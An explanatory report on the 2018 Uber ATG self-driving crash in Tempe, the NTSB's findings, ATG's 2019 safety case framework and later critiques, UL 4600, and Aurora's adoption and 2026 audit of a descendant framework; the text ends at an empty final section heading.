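# Uber ATG's safety case framework after the 2018 Tempe crash

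## The Tempe crash and what investigators found

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) developed self-driving vehicles for the ride-hailing company. Uber set up the division in 2015, with headquarters in Pittsburgh. By early 2018 it employed more than 1,000 people and was testing on public roads in several cities. On the night of March 18, 2018, an ATG test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. ATG published a safety case framework for its vehicles in July 2019.

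A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. A developer might claim, for example, that its vehicle will stop for people who cross the road outside a crosswalk. The argument states what must be true for the claim to hold (the sensors detect the person, the software predicts their path, and the brakes act in time), and the evidence is the tests or records that support each step. The scope specifies the roads, speeds and conditions that the claim covers. A safety case framework lays out the claims without the evidence needed to establish them.

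Most public knowledge of the crash comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents and makes recommendations but does not regulate. Investigators checked the vehicle's recorded motion against Volvo's data modules, and the two agreed. They relied on data from ATG for how the software had classified what was in front of the vehicle.

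### The last six seconds

The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 to which ATG had added an automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive without human input. It had a roof-mounted lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), eight radars and a set of cameras. The system worked only on routes that ATG had mapped in advance. The car was on one of these routes, an 11.2-mile loop through Tempe that the fleet had driven about 50,000 times. A vehicle operator, an employee whose job was to watch the road and take over when necessary, sat in the driver's seat. The road was dry and lit by streetlights, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet ahead.

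The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the system's data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No path; not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and left lane |
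| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; no room left to steer around; braking withheld |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the system |

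The vehicle slowed slightly after 2.5 seconds for a right turn at the next intersection, not in response to Herzberg.

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but ATG's software failed to predict that she would walk across the road at right angles to the traffic. The software sorted each object into a class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other"), gave most classes a goal, and predicted possible paths from that goal and the object's earlier positions, known as its tracking history. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software discarded this history whenever an object's class changed, so it then treated Herzberg as a new object with no past movement. If her new class was "other", she had no goal either, and the software predicted that she would stay where she was. When she stayed in one class long enough to build up some history, the software gave her the wrong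 goal. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane to continue along that lane, so it predicted that path for her.

The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use a pedestrian's observed movement to predict that she would cross, but only while it continued to classify her as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. ATG knew that people crossed in the middle of the block. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and trainees on ATG's closed course practised with motorised dummies that stepped into the road.

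At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software placed her fully in the SUV's path, and a third design choice took effect. ATG defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed (a rate called jerk). In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. ATG called this "action suppression" and said it was there because false alarms could cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. If the hazard remained after that second, the software braked to its limit only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even if harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

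The design therefore relied on the operator to handle the emergency but did not alert her when the suppression began. The first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

### What braking could have done

The braking limits alone did not make the collision unavoidable. The calculation below is this report's own, based on the NTSB's figures, and it ignores any delay in the brakes.

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the vehicle was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact and moving at 44.8 mph (20.0 m/s). With jerk capped at 5 m/s³, braking would have taken 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum of 7 m/s². In that time the vehicle would have travelled about 26 metres and slowed by 4.9 m/s to 15.1 m/s. Stopping from that speed at 7 m/s² would have taken another 15.1² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 16 metres. The vehicle would therefore have stopped in about 42 metres (roughly 140 feet), about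 100 feet short of the point of impact.

Based on the recorded speeds, the vehicle was only about 73 feet from the point of impact with 1.2 seconds left. Stopping within the same limits would have taken about 130 feet. The last chance to do so passed a little more than two seconds before impact, while the software classified Herzberg as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

The same method gives a rough estimate of how much the decision not to brake for mitigation mattered. If the vehicle had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact under the old limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39, because the jerk cap kept the brakes from building up force quickly. With the same maximum braking and the looser cap of 20 m/s³ that ATG later adopted, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. Removing action suppression, the best-known detail of the crash, would have changed little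 without also loosening the jerk cap.

### The operator, and the safeguards behind her

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. During the 31.5 minutes that the vehicle was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 34 percent of the time. In roughly the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. She looked down about six seconds before impact and back up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start a response that prevented the crash. The dashcam footage makes the street look darker than it was. In a night-time test four days after the crash, an officer driving the same SUV could see a stand-in with a bicycle from 637 feet.

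Because a system under development will fail, investigators focused on the safeguards ATG had in place for those failures. They found that ATG had reduced these safeguards in several places. They did not fault ATG for having imperfect software.

The Volvo came with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians, but ATG had them switch off whenever its own system was driving. Volvo's and ATG's radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. However, the simulations were run by the manufacturer and assumed ideal sensors, and the car's speed that night was around the 43 mph limit for the pedestrian function. A track test by Thatcham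 Research, a British organisation, is stronger evidence. It used the same model at the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

Until the autumn of 2017, two ATG employees rode in each test vehicle, one watching the road and the other logging events on a laptop. ATG then removed the second employee and had the driver log events on a simplified tablet. This let ATG put more vehicles on the road, but it increased the driver's workload and left no one else in the car to notice hazards. A second employee would probably also have discouraged the driver from using a phone.

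Closer supervision might have made up for some of this. Every vehicle had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, ATG caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash. That operator had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

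ATG also lacked an adequate process for assessing risk. It had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations filled that role without experience in safety management. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, ATG had a technical system safety team but no division responsible for the safety of operations.

Most of these decisions had a defensible reason when ATG made them, but they all relied on the operator, and nobody at ATG was responsible for assessing their combined effect. A developer has to make that assessment when it writes a safety case. ATG would have needed evidence that operators were watching to support the claim that they would catch what the software missed. Infrequent checks had found eighteen phone violations, which were evidence against that claim.

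### Probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing factors at ATG, which were inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate mechanisms against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired (blood tests showed methamphetamine) and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing. Arizona imposed no conditions on developers testing with an operator on board beyond those for ordinary traffic.

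A commentator on the website Visual Expert objects that this ranking blames the operator and ignores the Board's own contributing factors. The objection has some merit, though "ignores" is too strong because the organisational failings fill much of the report. The NTSB wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation and called the operator's prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. If such lapses are typical, a company that relies on operators not having them has made the more basic mistake. However, streaming a show for an entire drive is more serious than letting one's mind wander, and she was breaking a rule that ATG had taught her.

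The ranking has no legal force. The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Prosecutors originally charged the operator with negligent homicide, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment on July 28, 2023, and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

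Investigating a single crash can show how it happened and which missing safeguards could have prevented it. It cannot establish how often the same software misjudged a pedestrian without causing harm, or how ATG compared with its competitors. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his Senate testimony as the Board's chairman, Sumwalt (2019) said that the Board remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other developers running similar tests. The concern was reasonable, but the Tempe investigation had not examined those companies.

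### Changes at ATG and the Board's recommendations

ATG stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and did not resume for nine months. During the pause it ran an internal audit and commissioned an outside review of its safety culture, led by the law firm LeClairRyan with Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB. Global Legal Post's *Lawyers report on Uber self-driving safety issues* gives the review's release date as October 30, 2018. The reviewers recommended a safety management system (an organisation-wide process for finding, controlling and reviewing risks), a senior manager for operational safety, and unannounced checks on operators. They were also cautious about how quickly these changes could work. The Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018) reported that they cited James Reason, a British expert on human error, for the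 point that a safety culture grows slowly out of "practical and down-to-earth measures" rather than appearing ready-made after a brush with disaster.

On November 2, 2018, ATG published a voluntary safety self-assessment. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, invites these reports from developers but does not approve them. ATG described its safety plans in the report and said it was working on a safety case, but did not present one. It filed an update in August 2020. *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) reports that ATG promised in the update to publish more safety information.

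Testing resumed on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then ATG had changed each of the mechanisms that failed in Tempe. The software now kept an object's tracking history when its class changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. ATG had also removed action suppression, and the vehicle would brake hard even if braking could only soften an impact. Volvo's warning and emergency braking systems, which ATG had switched off because of an incompatibility with its own system, now stayed on. ATG had fixed the incompatibility in less than a year by moving its radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system took priority.

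After the crash, ATG went back to putting two people in every vehicle and gave them the title "mission specialist". A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the specialist in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. ATG limited time in that seat to four hours per shift. It also created a safety department separate from the development teams and began building a safety management system, which it expected to take four or five years. The NTSB noted that ATG had planned some of these changes before the crash.

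ATG then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted her crossing, and began braking more than four seconds before that moment. The braking claim is easy to believe, since 88 metres is about twice the distance that even the old limits required. The classification claim is harder to judge from outside, because ATG ran the test itself on the case its engineers had most reason to get right, and success there is weak evidence of how the software would handle another unusual pedestrian. ATG's statement that false alarms had not increased without action suppression is similarly limited, because it was based on driving at 25 mph or less.

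The NTSB judged that the changes "begin" to address the deficiencies, and it issued six recommendations. It asked NHTSA to require the self-assessments from anyone testing on public roads (H-19-47) and to evaluate them, including whether developers monitor their operators adequately (H-19-48). NHTSA had received 16 self-assessments by then, while California alone had issued test permits to 62 developers. NHTSA (2020) replied by letter the following March. The NTSB asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and operator inattention (H-19-49), and to have a group of experts review it before granting a permit (H-19-50). It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to urge the other states to take the same two steps (H-19-51). It asked ATG to complete its safety management system (H-19-52).

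None of the six recommendations asks for a safety case. ATG had published its framework four months before the Board adopted them.

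## What Uber published and what outside experts found in it

The self-assessment that ATG published in November 2018 did not contain a safety case. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed this out the same month in *Uber ATG Safety Report* (Koopman, 2018). He thought the self-assessment was perhaps the most thorough that any developer had released. But the only plan he could find for proving the vehicles safe without an operator was to drive them until failures became rare enough. He hoped ATG would publish a high-level version of its safety case and have outsiders evaluate it.

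ATG published an outline eight months later, on July 16, 2019. It released the Safety Case Framework under a Creative Commons licence, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, so other developers could borrow and modify it. ATG kept a master copy, which it said it would continue to update. Nat Beuse, ATG's head of safety and a former NHTSA official, told Quartz that ATG was proposing "an entire industry approach". Under this approach, regulators could set benchmarks, such as an acceptable failure rate, and companies would certify for themselves that they met them, as American carmakers already do.

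ATG revised the framework in 2020. In its updated self-assessment that August, it listed the framework among its improvements and promised to open it to peer review, as Laing reported. ATG published no evidence with either version, so nobody outside the company could check any of the claims.

Even so, ATG had shown the public more of its safety reasoning than its competitors had. Aurora's *Tenacity and Grit* credits ATG with being the first self-driving company to share such a framework. Aurora, itself a developer, bought ATG, so it had a reason to be generous. But Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues (2023) also write in *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* that developers had been reluctant to share their safety cases or even reveal the format.

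### How to read the diagram

ATG drew the framework in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram format that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the symbols. A rectangle holds a claim, or "goal". Arrows lead from each goal to the narrower goals that support it, and a finished chain ends in a circle that refers to a piece of evidence, such as a test report. A parallelogram holds a "strategy", which explains how the narrower goals support the wider one. Other shapes hold the context in which a claim applies and the assumptions behind it. A hollow diamond under a goal means that the author has deliberately left it undeveloped.

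An author who draws two goals under a third is asserting that if both are true, the third is true. A critic can challenge this by showing that one of the supporting goals is false, or that both could be true and still not be enough. Suppose a developer supports the claim "operators will catch what the software misses" with "operators have completed their training" and "operators hold valid licences". A trained, licensed operator who is watching television could still fail to catch what the software misses. The notation makes such gaps easier to find, but the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group cautions that using it does not establish that an argument is true.

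### The five branches

ATG's top claim was that its self-driving vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". It divided this claim according to five safety principles it already used. Three weeks before the release, *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop* (Kenner, 2019), a set of slides by ATG's director of product safety engineering, had presented the safety case as showing that ATG conformed to these principles.

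Aurora later built its own framework on the same five headings. The table paraphrases Aurora's claims and the explanations in its *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) as a guide to what each heading covers.

| Branch | Claim | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| G1 Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation | Design, engineering and testing, including unusual driving situations |
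| G2 Fail-safe | The vehicle is acceptably safe when something fails | Detecting faults and responding to them safely |
| G3 Continuously improving | The company evaluates and resolves every identified issue that poses an unreasonable risk | Data from the fleet and active searches for new risks |
| G4 Resilient | The vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | Attackers, abuse of the vehicle and adverse events |
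| G5 Trustworthy | The company is trustworthy | Safety culture, openness and outside review |

The trustworthy branch is the least like ordinary engineering because it makes the developer's own management part of the safety argument. This was sensible after Tempe, since the NTSB found that ATG's contributions to the crash stemmed from its safety culture.

The resilient branch shows how the argument moves from a broad claim to a specific one. Hunter (2019) quotes two of the branch's claims in *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, a message to a mailing list for system safety engineers. G4.3, which sits under G4, is "Potential harm from cyber intrusion is appropriately mitigated". G4.3.4.2, two levels below G4.3, is "Over the air updates minimise duration of cyber vulnerabilities". The likely reasoning is that an attacker can exploit a software flaw until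 the developer fixes it, and sending the fix to the whole fleet by radio avoids waiting for each car to visit a workshop.

Bruce Hunter objected that updates may threaten safety as much as the intrusions they are meant to prevent. A faulty update can reach the whole fleet as quickly as a good one. ATG could have proved G4.3.4.2 with records of how fast it fixed flaws, even if those fixes had made the cars more dangerous. A team that judged itself on this claim alone would also have a reason to hurry its testing. ATG also needed to claim that it tests each update thoroughly before sending it out. It may have made that claim elsewhere in the diagram, and GSN lets an author link a goal to several others, but the two claims have to be considered together.

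### Applying the framework to Tempe

Applying the five branches to the Tempe crash illustrates what ATG would have had to prove beforehand, though this is not ATG's own analysis.

The pedestrian's crossing belongs under the Proficient branch. People cross between intersections every day, so ATG would have needed to claim that its software could predict such crossings in normal driving. To support that claim, engineers would have needed tests with people crossing at night, at various distances, some of them pushing bicycles. While preparing those tests, they would have had to confront the software's inability to assign the goal of crossing to anyone away from a crosswalk. The one-second delay before emergency braking also belongs under Proficient. The Fail-safe branch would have helped much less, because the prediction errors and the delay came from ATG's software design rather than a broken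 part.

The operator's inattention is harder to place under a single heading. Aurora's later version has at least one claim about operators under Proficient, that only qualified operators can get vehicle keys. But using a phone at the wheel is also foreseeable misuse, which belongs under Resilient. The 18 phone violations ATG had already caught were safety issues to resolve under Continuously improving. Its failure to review the video recordings was a management weakness, which belongs under Trustworthy.

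When a problem fits under four headings, each department can assume that another is handling it. In *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, Beuse and Lieu (2023) describe a similar difficulty from their work at Aurora. Each claim needs one person responsible for completing the evidence, and it is hard to choose that person when several departments share the work.

Alvery Grazebrook, who worked at Airbus but gave only his own opinion, wrote on the same mailing list that he doubted ATG had covered the operator at all (Grazebrook, 2019). He found references to foreseeable misuse but nothing to ensure that a human could do the job ATG gave them. He allowed that the question might be moot if ATG meant the framework only for vehicles with no driver, but he could not find where ATG had stated this. If he read the diagram correctly, the omission was serious, because ATG was still testing with employees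 on board, as it had been when the Tempe crash happened.

### Edge Case Research and UL 4600

UL 4600, the main American standard for autonomous vehicle safety cases, has the same gap. The standard, which Underwriters Laboratories (2020) published on April 1, 2020, covers products that operate without human supervision but not road testing. Beuse and Lieu call this omission the most notable of several deliberate gaps, and Aurora had to write its own claims about operators to fill it.

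Edge Case Research, a Pittsburgh company that specialises in the safety of autonomous systems, had a large part in the standard. On April 26, 2018, about five weeks after the crash, its chief executive, Mike Wagner, spoke at an event held by Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American standards organisation. According to Mobility Engineering Tech, Deborah Prince, who managed UL's standards programme, then began talking with Wagner about writing a standard. Koopman, who was also Edge Case's chief technology officer, became the lead technical contributor.

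ATG was also involved in UL 4600. Beuse was among the first members of the 31-person panel that voted to approve the standard, and an Edge Case presentation (Fratrik and Nneji, 2020) lists ATG among the standard's industry supporters. These facts link the two companies through UL 4600, but they do not show that Edge Case helped write ATG's framework.

Edge Case also had ties to the wider industry. *Edge Case Research secures funding to develop AV safety assessment software* (Symonds, June 2019) reported that Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, had helped lead a $7 million investment in Edge Case and would join its board.

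UL 4600 is a 281-page standard for the safety case, not the vehicle, and it does not tell a developer which sensors to use. Each clause sets a requirement, followed by a list of prompts that range from mandatory to recommended. Many prompts concern things a developer might overlook, such as lightning striking a moving vehicle or a black strip of tyre tread on fresh black asphalt. Koopman explained that developers have to address only the items that matter for their vehicle.

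Under UL 4600, a developer audits its own safety case, and an independent assessor then reviews it. The assessor's independence is limited, because the assessor may be one of the developer's employees. The developer receives no special certification and does not have to announce the result. "The only people that know about it are the people in the room," Koopman said. An assessor can find that a developer has argued its case properly, but the standard does not set an acceptable level of risk.

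The standard also calls for monitoring after deployment, which Wagner and Carlan (2024) explain in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*. Developers collect evidence to support a claim and choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can reveal when the claim may be false. If an indicator passes its threshold, the developer investigates and may have to ground the fleet. The same method would suit supervised testing, which UL 4600 does not cover. For example, a developer could check the claim that operators watch the road by counting phone violations per hundred hours of reviewed video.

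### The framework measured against the standard

In 2021, two researchers with funding from the Japan Science and Technology Agency compared ATG's framework with UL 4600. They calculated ratios for how far the framework conformed to the standard and analysed the structure of the framework's argument.

Ratios like these need careful reading because ATG released the first version before the standard existed and did not claim to conform to it. A requirement could also fail either because ATG had never considered it or because ATG had left the relevant detail out of the public version, and an outsider cannot tell which. Claims as broad as G4.3 also leave a lot to the reader's judgement, since readers may disagree about whether "appropriately mitigated" is specific enough to satisfy a requirement on cybersecurity.

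Within a week of the release, Hunter had noticed that the framework lacked supporting strategies and context, which is a more basic gap. Without a strategy, the reader sees a claim and a list of supporting claims but no reason to believe the list is complete. The over-the-air update claim has this problem. A stated strategy, such as "argue over every way in which an attacker or a repair could affect driving", would have made the missing danger easier to spot.

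### The objections of July 2019

Several engineers, including Hunter and Grazebrook, discussed the framework on the mailing list that July. Their comments were quick reactions to a public document, not formal reviews, but some raised basic problems.

Martyn Thomas (2019) objected that ATG had left the hardest questions unanswered. It had not said "how safe is safe enough" or how anyone could prove that a vehicle had reached that level. He wanted ATG to develop one difficult goal, such as cybersecurity, far enough to show how the company would achieve it and prove that it had.

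ATG knew the question was open. Kenner had listed "Defining How Safe is Safe" among the industry's challenges, and ATG's 2018 self-assessment had said the company would need "tractable, credible metrics" to show that its vehicles drove more safely than people. The Eno Center for Transportation observed in *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics* (2018) that ATG had not fully developed any of its own.

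Cieslik and colleagues list several ways that other industries define acceptable safety. A developer can commit to reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, or to making its system at least as safe as the one it replaces. For self-driving vehicles, the criterion that gets the most attention is a "positive risk balance", which means that the vehicles are statistically safer than human drivers.

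That is very hard to prove before deployment. Koopman pointed out that even an average human driver would probably not have a fatal crash over the distance a small test fleet covers, so a clean record is little evidence about the risk of fatal crashes. Wagner and Carlan acknowledge the difficulty and propose that developers justify the first deployment with a combination of testing, rigorous engineering, a sound safety culture and feedback from the road. ATG therefore had a good excuse for not publishing statistical proof, but a weaker one for not naming the criterion it meant to satisfy, because without a criterion the developer can decide later what "acceptably safe" means.

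ATG did seek outside help with this in the summer of 2019, when it approached the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, for the study that became *Safe Enough*. Drawing on consultations and a public survey, the researchers examined ways of establishing that automated vehicles are acceptably safe and which of them appealed to different groups. ATG had already commissioned a RAND study on measuring safety in 2017, before the crash. The new commission suggests that ATG took Thomas's question seriously. It also means that ATG was still looking for an answer in the same summer that it published a top claim that depended on one.

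Michael Jackson (2019) objected that ATG had not stated where its vehicles would operate. He argued that every design relies on assumptions about its environment, and that engineers must state them and assess the risk that they are wrong. "Public roads" does not specify a city, a speed or a type of weather. Another contributor, Olwen Morgan, had gone further and argued that ATG's strategy was largely irrelevant because the company did not control the roads. Jackson thought this was too strong, because a developer could restrict its vehicles to a small area it understood well, such as a gated retirement community where low-speed taxis meet only pedestrians and golf buggies.

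ATG could have left a marked space in its framework for the operational design domain, the roads, speeds and conditions in which the system is designed to work. A template can include such a space even if the developer adds the environment when it writes each safety case, as Aurora later did with its own framework. The software in the Tempe crash assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, which built in an assumption about the environment that ATG's own operators knew was false. Engineers who had to write that assumption down would have had a better chance of catching it.

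Thomas also asked why ATG was reinventing methods instead of starting with those of Airbus, Siemens and Boeing and adding what self-driving cars need. This was partly unfair, because the safety case itself came from older industries, including British chemical plants in the 1980s, and Uber told Quartz that some of its material could be found in a typical airline manual. Boeing was also an awkward model that summer, after two 737 Max crashes had killed 346 people. Quartz cited the crashes as a warning about relying on manufacturers to certify their own aircraft, and that warning applies equally to the self-certification that ATG wanted to keep.

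Hunter's most serious complaint was that ATG should have completed and agreed its safety case before it began road trials. He wrote that other industries would have required this. ATG answered that its operators kept the testing safe, and Koopman had accepted in 2018 that many questions about the software could wait as long as they did. On that reasoning, ATG needed the claims about its operators first, but Grazebrook could not find them.

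Hunter, though critical, was glad that ATG had made the framework public and noted that it had meant to publish only the first layers. Noah Zych, ATG's chief of staff, told the Automated Vehicles Symposium in Orlando that the framework was "imperfect" and that the industry could not standardise an approach until someone had shown what worked.

BJ Martin (2019), who led safety and certification work at the engineering firm Nova Systems, gave the strongest defence on the mailing list. He wrote that ATG had acted late but without a regulator forcing it to, while other developers had written only marketing material in their voluntary submissions to NHTSA. He thought ATG had challenged them to be equally open. Comparing ATG with those submissions sets a low standard, and safety advocates also complained that the submissions were marketing, according to Laing. Jason Levine of the Center for Auto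 Safety, a consumer group, drew a different conclusion from that complaint, arguing that a regulator focused on consumers would long ago have required every company testing on public roads to report useful safety details regularly.

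## What later self-driving developers and regulators did

Uber gave up building self-driving cars less than seventeen months after ATG published the framework. On December 7, 2020, it agreed to hand ATG to Aurora, which was developing one driving system for trucks and cars. Crowe (2020) reported in *Uber sells self-driving unit to Aurora, ending a tumultuous era* that Uber invested $400 million in Aurora for a 26 percent stake in the combined company, and that ATG's 1,200 employees would join Aurora's 600. Aurora (2020) praised ATG's "strong safety culture" in announcing the deal but did not mention the framework.

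Nat Beuse, the framework's main promoter and ATG's head of safety, moved to Aurora with ATG's staff and took the same job there. Aurora introduced him to the public in March 2021 (Aurora, 2021).

### Aurora's version of the framework

Aurora published its own framework in August 2021, keeping ATG's five principles and the wording of ATG's top claim. Wagner and Carlan write that Aurora adopted ATG's framework. Together with the shared wording and the transfer of staff, their account is good evidence that Aurora's framework came directly from ATG's. In its announcement, Aurora (2021) does not credit Uber and calls itself the only company "currently operating in our industry" to have shared such a framework, which excludes ATG because ATG no longer existed.

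Aurora made several changes, some of which address objections that engineers raised in July 2019. Hunter complained that ATG gave no strategies or context for its claims. Aurora described its argument as having layers of strategies and context, and its *An Overview of the Safety Case Framework* (2021) describes a mixture of GSN and ordinary prose. Jackson complained that "public roads" is not an environment. Aurora kept the phrase in its top claim but specifies the roads and the vehicle each time it derives a safety case from the framework.

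Thomas's question, how safe is safe enough, remained open. In the announcement, Beuse responded by dividing "acceptably safe" into the five principles and then dividing each principle further. This breakdown shows what Aurora will look at, but it does not specify how much risk the company will accept. In his March interview with Aurora, Beuse had rejected "as good as a human driver" as a target because human drivers are involved in nearly 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States, but he did not give a numerical target instead.

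Aurora published the top four levels of claims. For instance, it claims to measure safety performance indicators and use them to monitor safety (G3.1). The published levels do not include which indicators Aurora uses or what reading would make it stop driving.

### How Aurora turns the framework into a safety case

Aurora treats the framework as a master list and picks from it the claims that apply to a given vehicle and operation. It calls this tailoring. Aurora (2022) gave the approximate size of three of the resulting cases:

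| Operation on public roads | Claims |
|---|---|
| Aurora's vehicles, with an operator at the wheel | 200 |
| Aurora's vehicles, with no operator | Almost 500 |
| Customers' vehicles, with no operator | 550 |

The count more than doubles when the operator leaves because the vehicle has to take over the operator's work. Beuse and Lieu explain that claims about hiring, training and monitoring operators no longer apply. New claims are added, such as the claim that the vehicle can bring itself to a safe state after a fault. The safety case for testing with an operator fills the gap that Grazebrook thought he had found in ATG's diagram, since it covers the operator, whose attention the test depends on. It also partly addresses Hunter's complaint that ATG should have finished a safety case before its road trials.

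After Aurora chooses the claims, it assigns each one to a team to gather evidence, then assesses whether the evidence is good enough. A Safety Review Board of senior leaders and executives makes the final decision and can approve the operation, attach conditions or postpone it. The board's members know the company's launch dates and finances. They are answerable for the decision, but their review is not an outside check.

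On May 1, Aurora (2025) announced that it had "closed", or completed, its first safety case for driverless trucks and begun regular deliveries between Dallas and Houston with nobody driving. The trucks had covered just over 1,200 miles without a driver. The system had previously driven three million miles over four years of supervised hauls.

It is unclear how much of the completed case any regulator saw. Aurora said it had "briefed" three federal agencies, including NHTSA and the NTSB, and several Texas bodies on the system's readiness. Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US* reported that Aurora had "shared" the case with regulators. An agency that has the case itself can look for weak claims, which a short briefing may not allow. Aurora's own wording is more modest and probably the safer guide. Neither account says that an agency approved the case.

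Aurora published a summary of its safety case, the *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025). It has chapters that follow the framework's principles, with sections on fault detection, cybersecurity and how the company decides to release new software. Beuse and Lieu had recommended this kind of report two years earlier because they thought few readers would read thousands of pieces of evidence. A summary falls short of their other recommendation, that every company in the field openly share its safety case.

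### The 2026 audit

In June 2026, about a year after Aurora's trucks started running without drivers, Edge Case announced the results of a three-month audit of Aurora's safety case. Edge Case is the Pittsburgh company that had a large part in UL 4600. Its auditors reviewed the structure of the whole case and checked a sample of claims that they selected themselves. They compared Aurora's work with NHTSA's list of safety elements and with industry standards, including UL 4600. They concluded that the case was well structured, broadly in line with industry best practice and actively maintained.

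The announcement does not state how many claims the auditors sampled, how they chose them, or whether they found any faults. If, for example, ten of a case's 500 claims lack adequate evidence, an auditor who checks 50 at random has about a 35 percent chance of missing all ten. An experienced auditor would do better by checking the claims most likely to be weak, but a reader of the announcement cannot tell whether that happened. Edge Case nevertheless presented the result as emphasising the system's "readiness for America's highways", a bigger conclusion than a sample of claims can support by itself.

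Edge Case, which did the audit, has ties to Aurora. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, helped fund Edge Case in 2019 and still sits on its board. Edge Case disclosed this in the announcement and said he does not help select projects or influence the content of its reports. It did not say whether he still owns shares. Aurora has also listed an Edge Case engineer, Victoria Nneji, among its outside safety advisers.

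Keeping Urmson away from the report addresses direct interference, but the auditors were still judging Aurora, which had hired them and whose chief executive helps oversee their employer.

Edge Case's older connection to ATG may matter more. Wagner and Carlan, writing as Edge Case employees, said that a team from the company reviewed ATG's framework before ATG published it in 2019. So Edge Case reviewed the framework, helped write the standard, and then assessed a descendant of the framework against that standard. This can be a problem even if everyone acted in good faith, because auditors who share a client's view of what a good safety case looks like are less likely to notice what that view leaves out. Engineers with no stake in the approach, such as the critics on the 2019 mailing list, might have asked different questions.

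Aurora still went beyond the minimum in UL 4600, which would have let it use one of its own employees as the assessor. Its audit also seems to have examined the substance of the safety case more closely than the one Waymo commissioned. Waymo (2025) reported that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme by reviewing its policies and interviewing staff to see whether they followed them. TÜV SÜD has no comparable known tie to Waymo, but it examined how Waymo manages its safety case, and Waymo's account does not describe it as testing whether the individual claims were true. Gatik, another trucking developer, passed an independent review of its safety case before either company, in April 2025, according to The Robot Report.

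### Waymo's method and the question of influence

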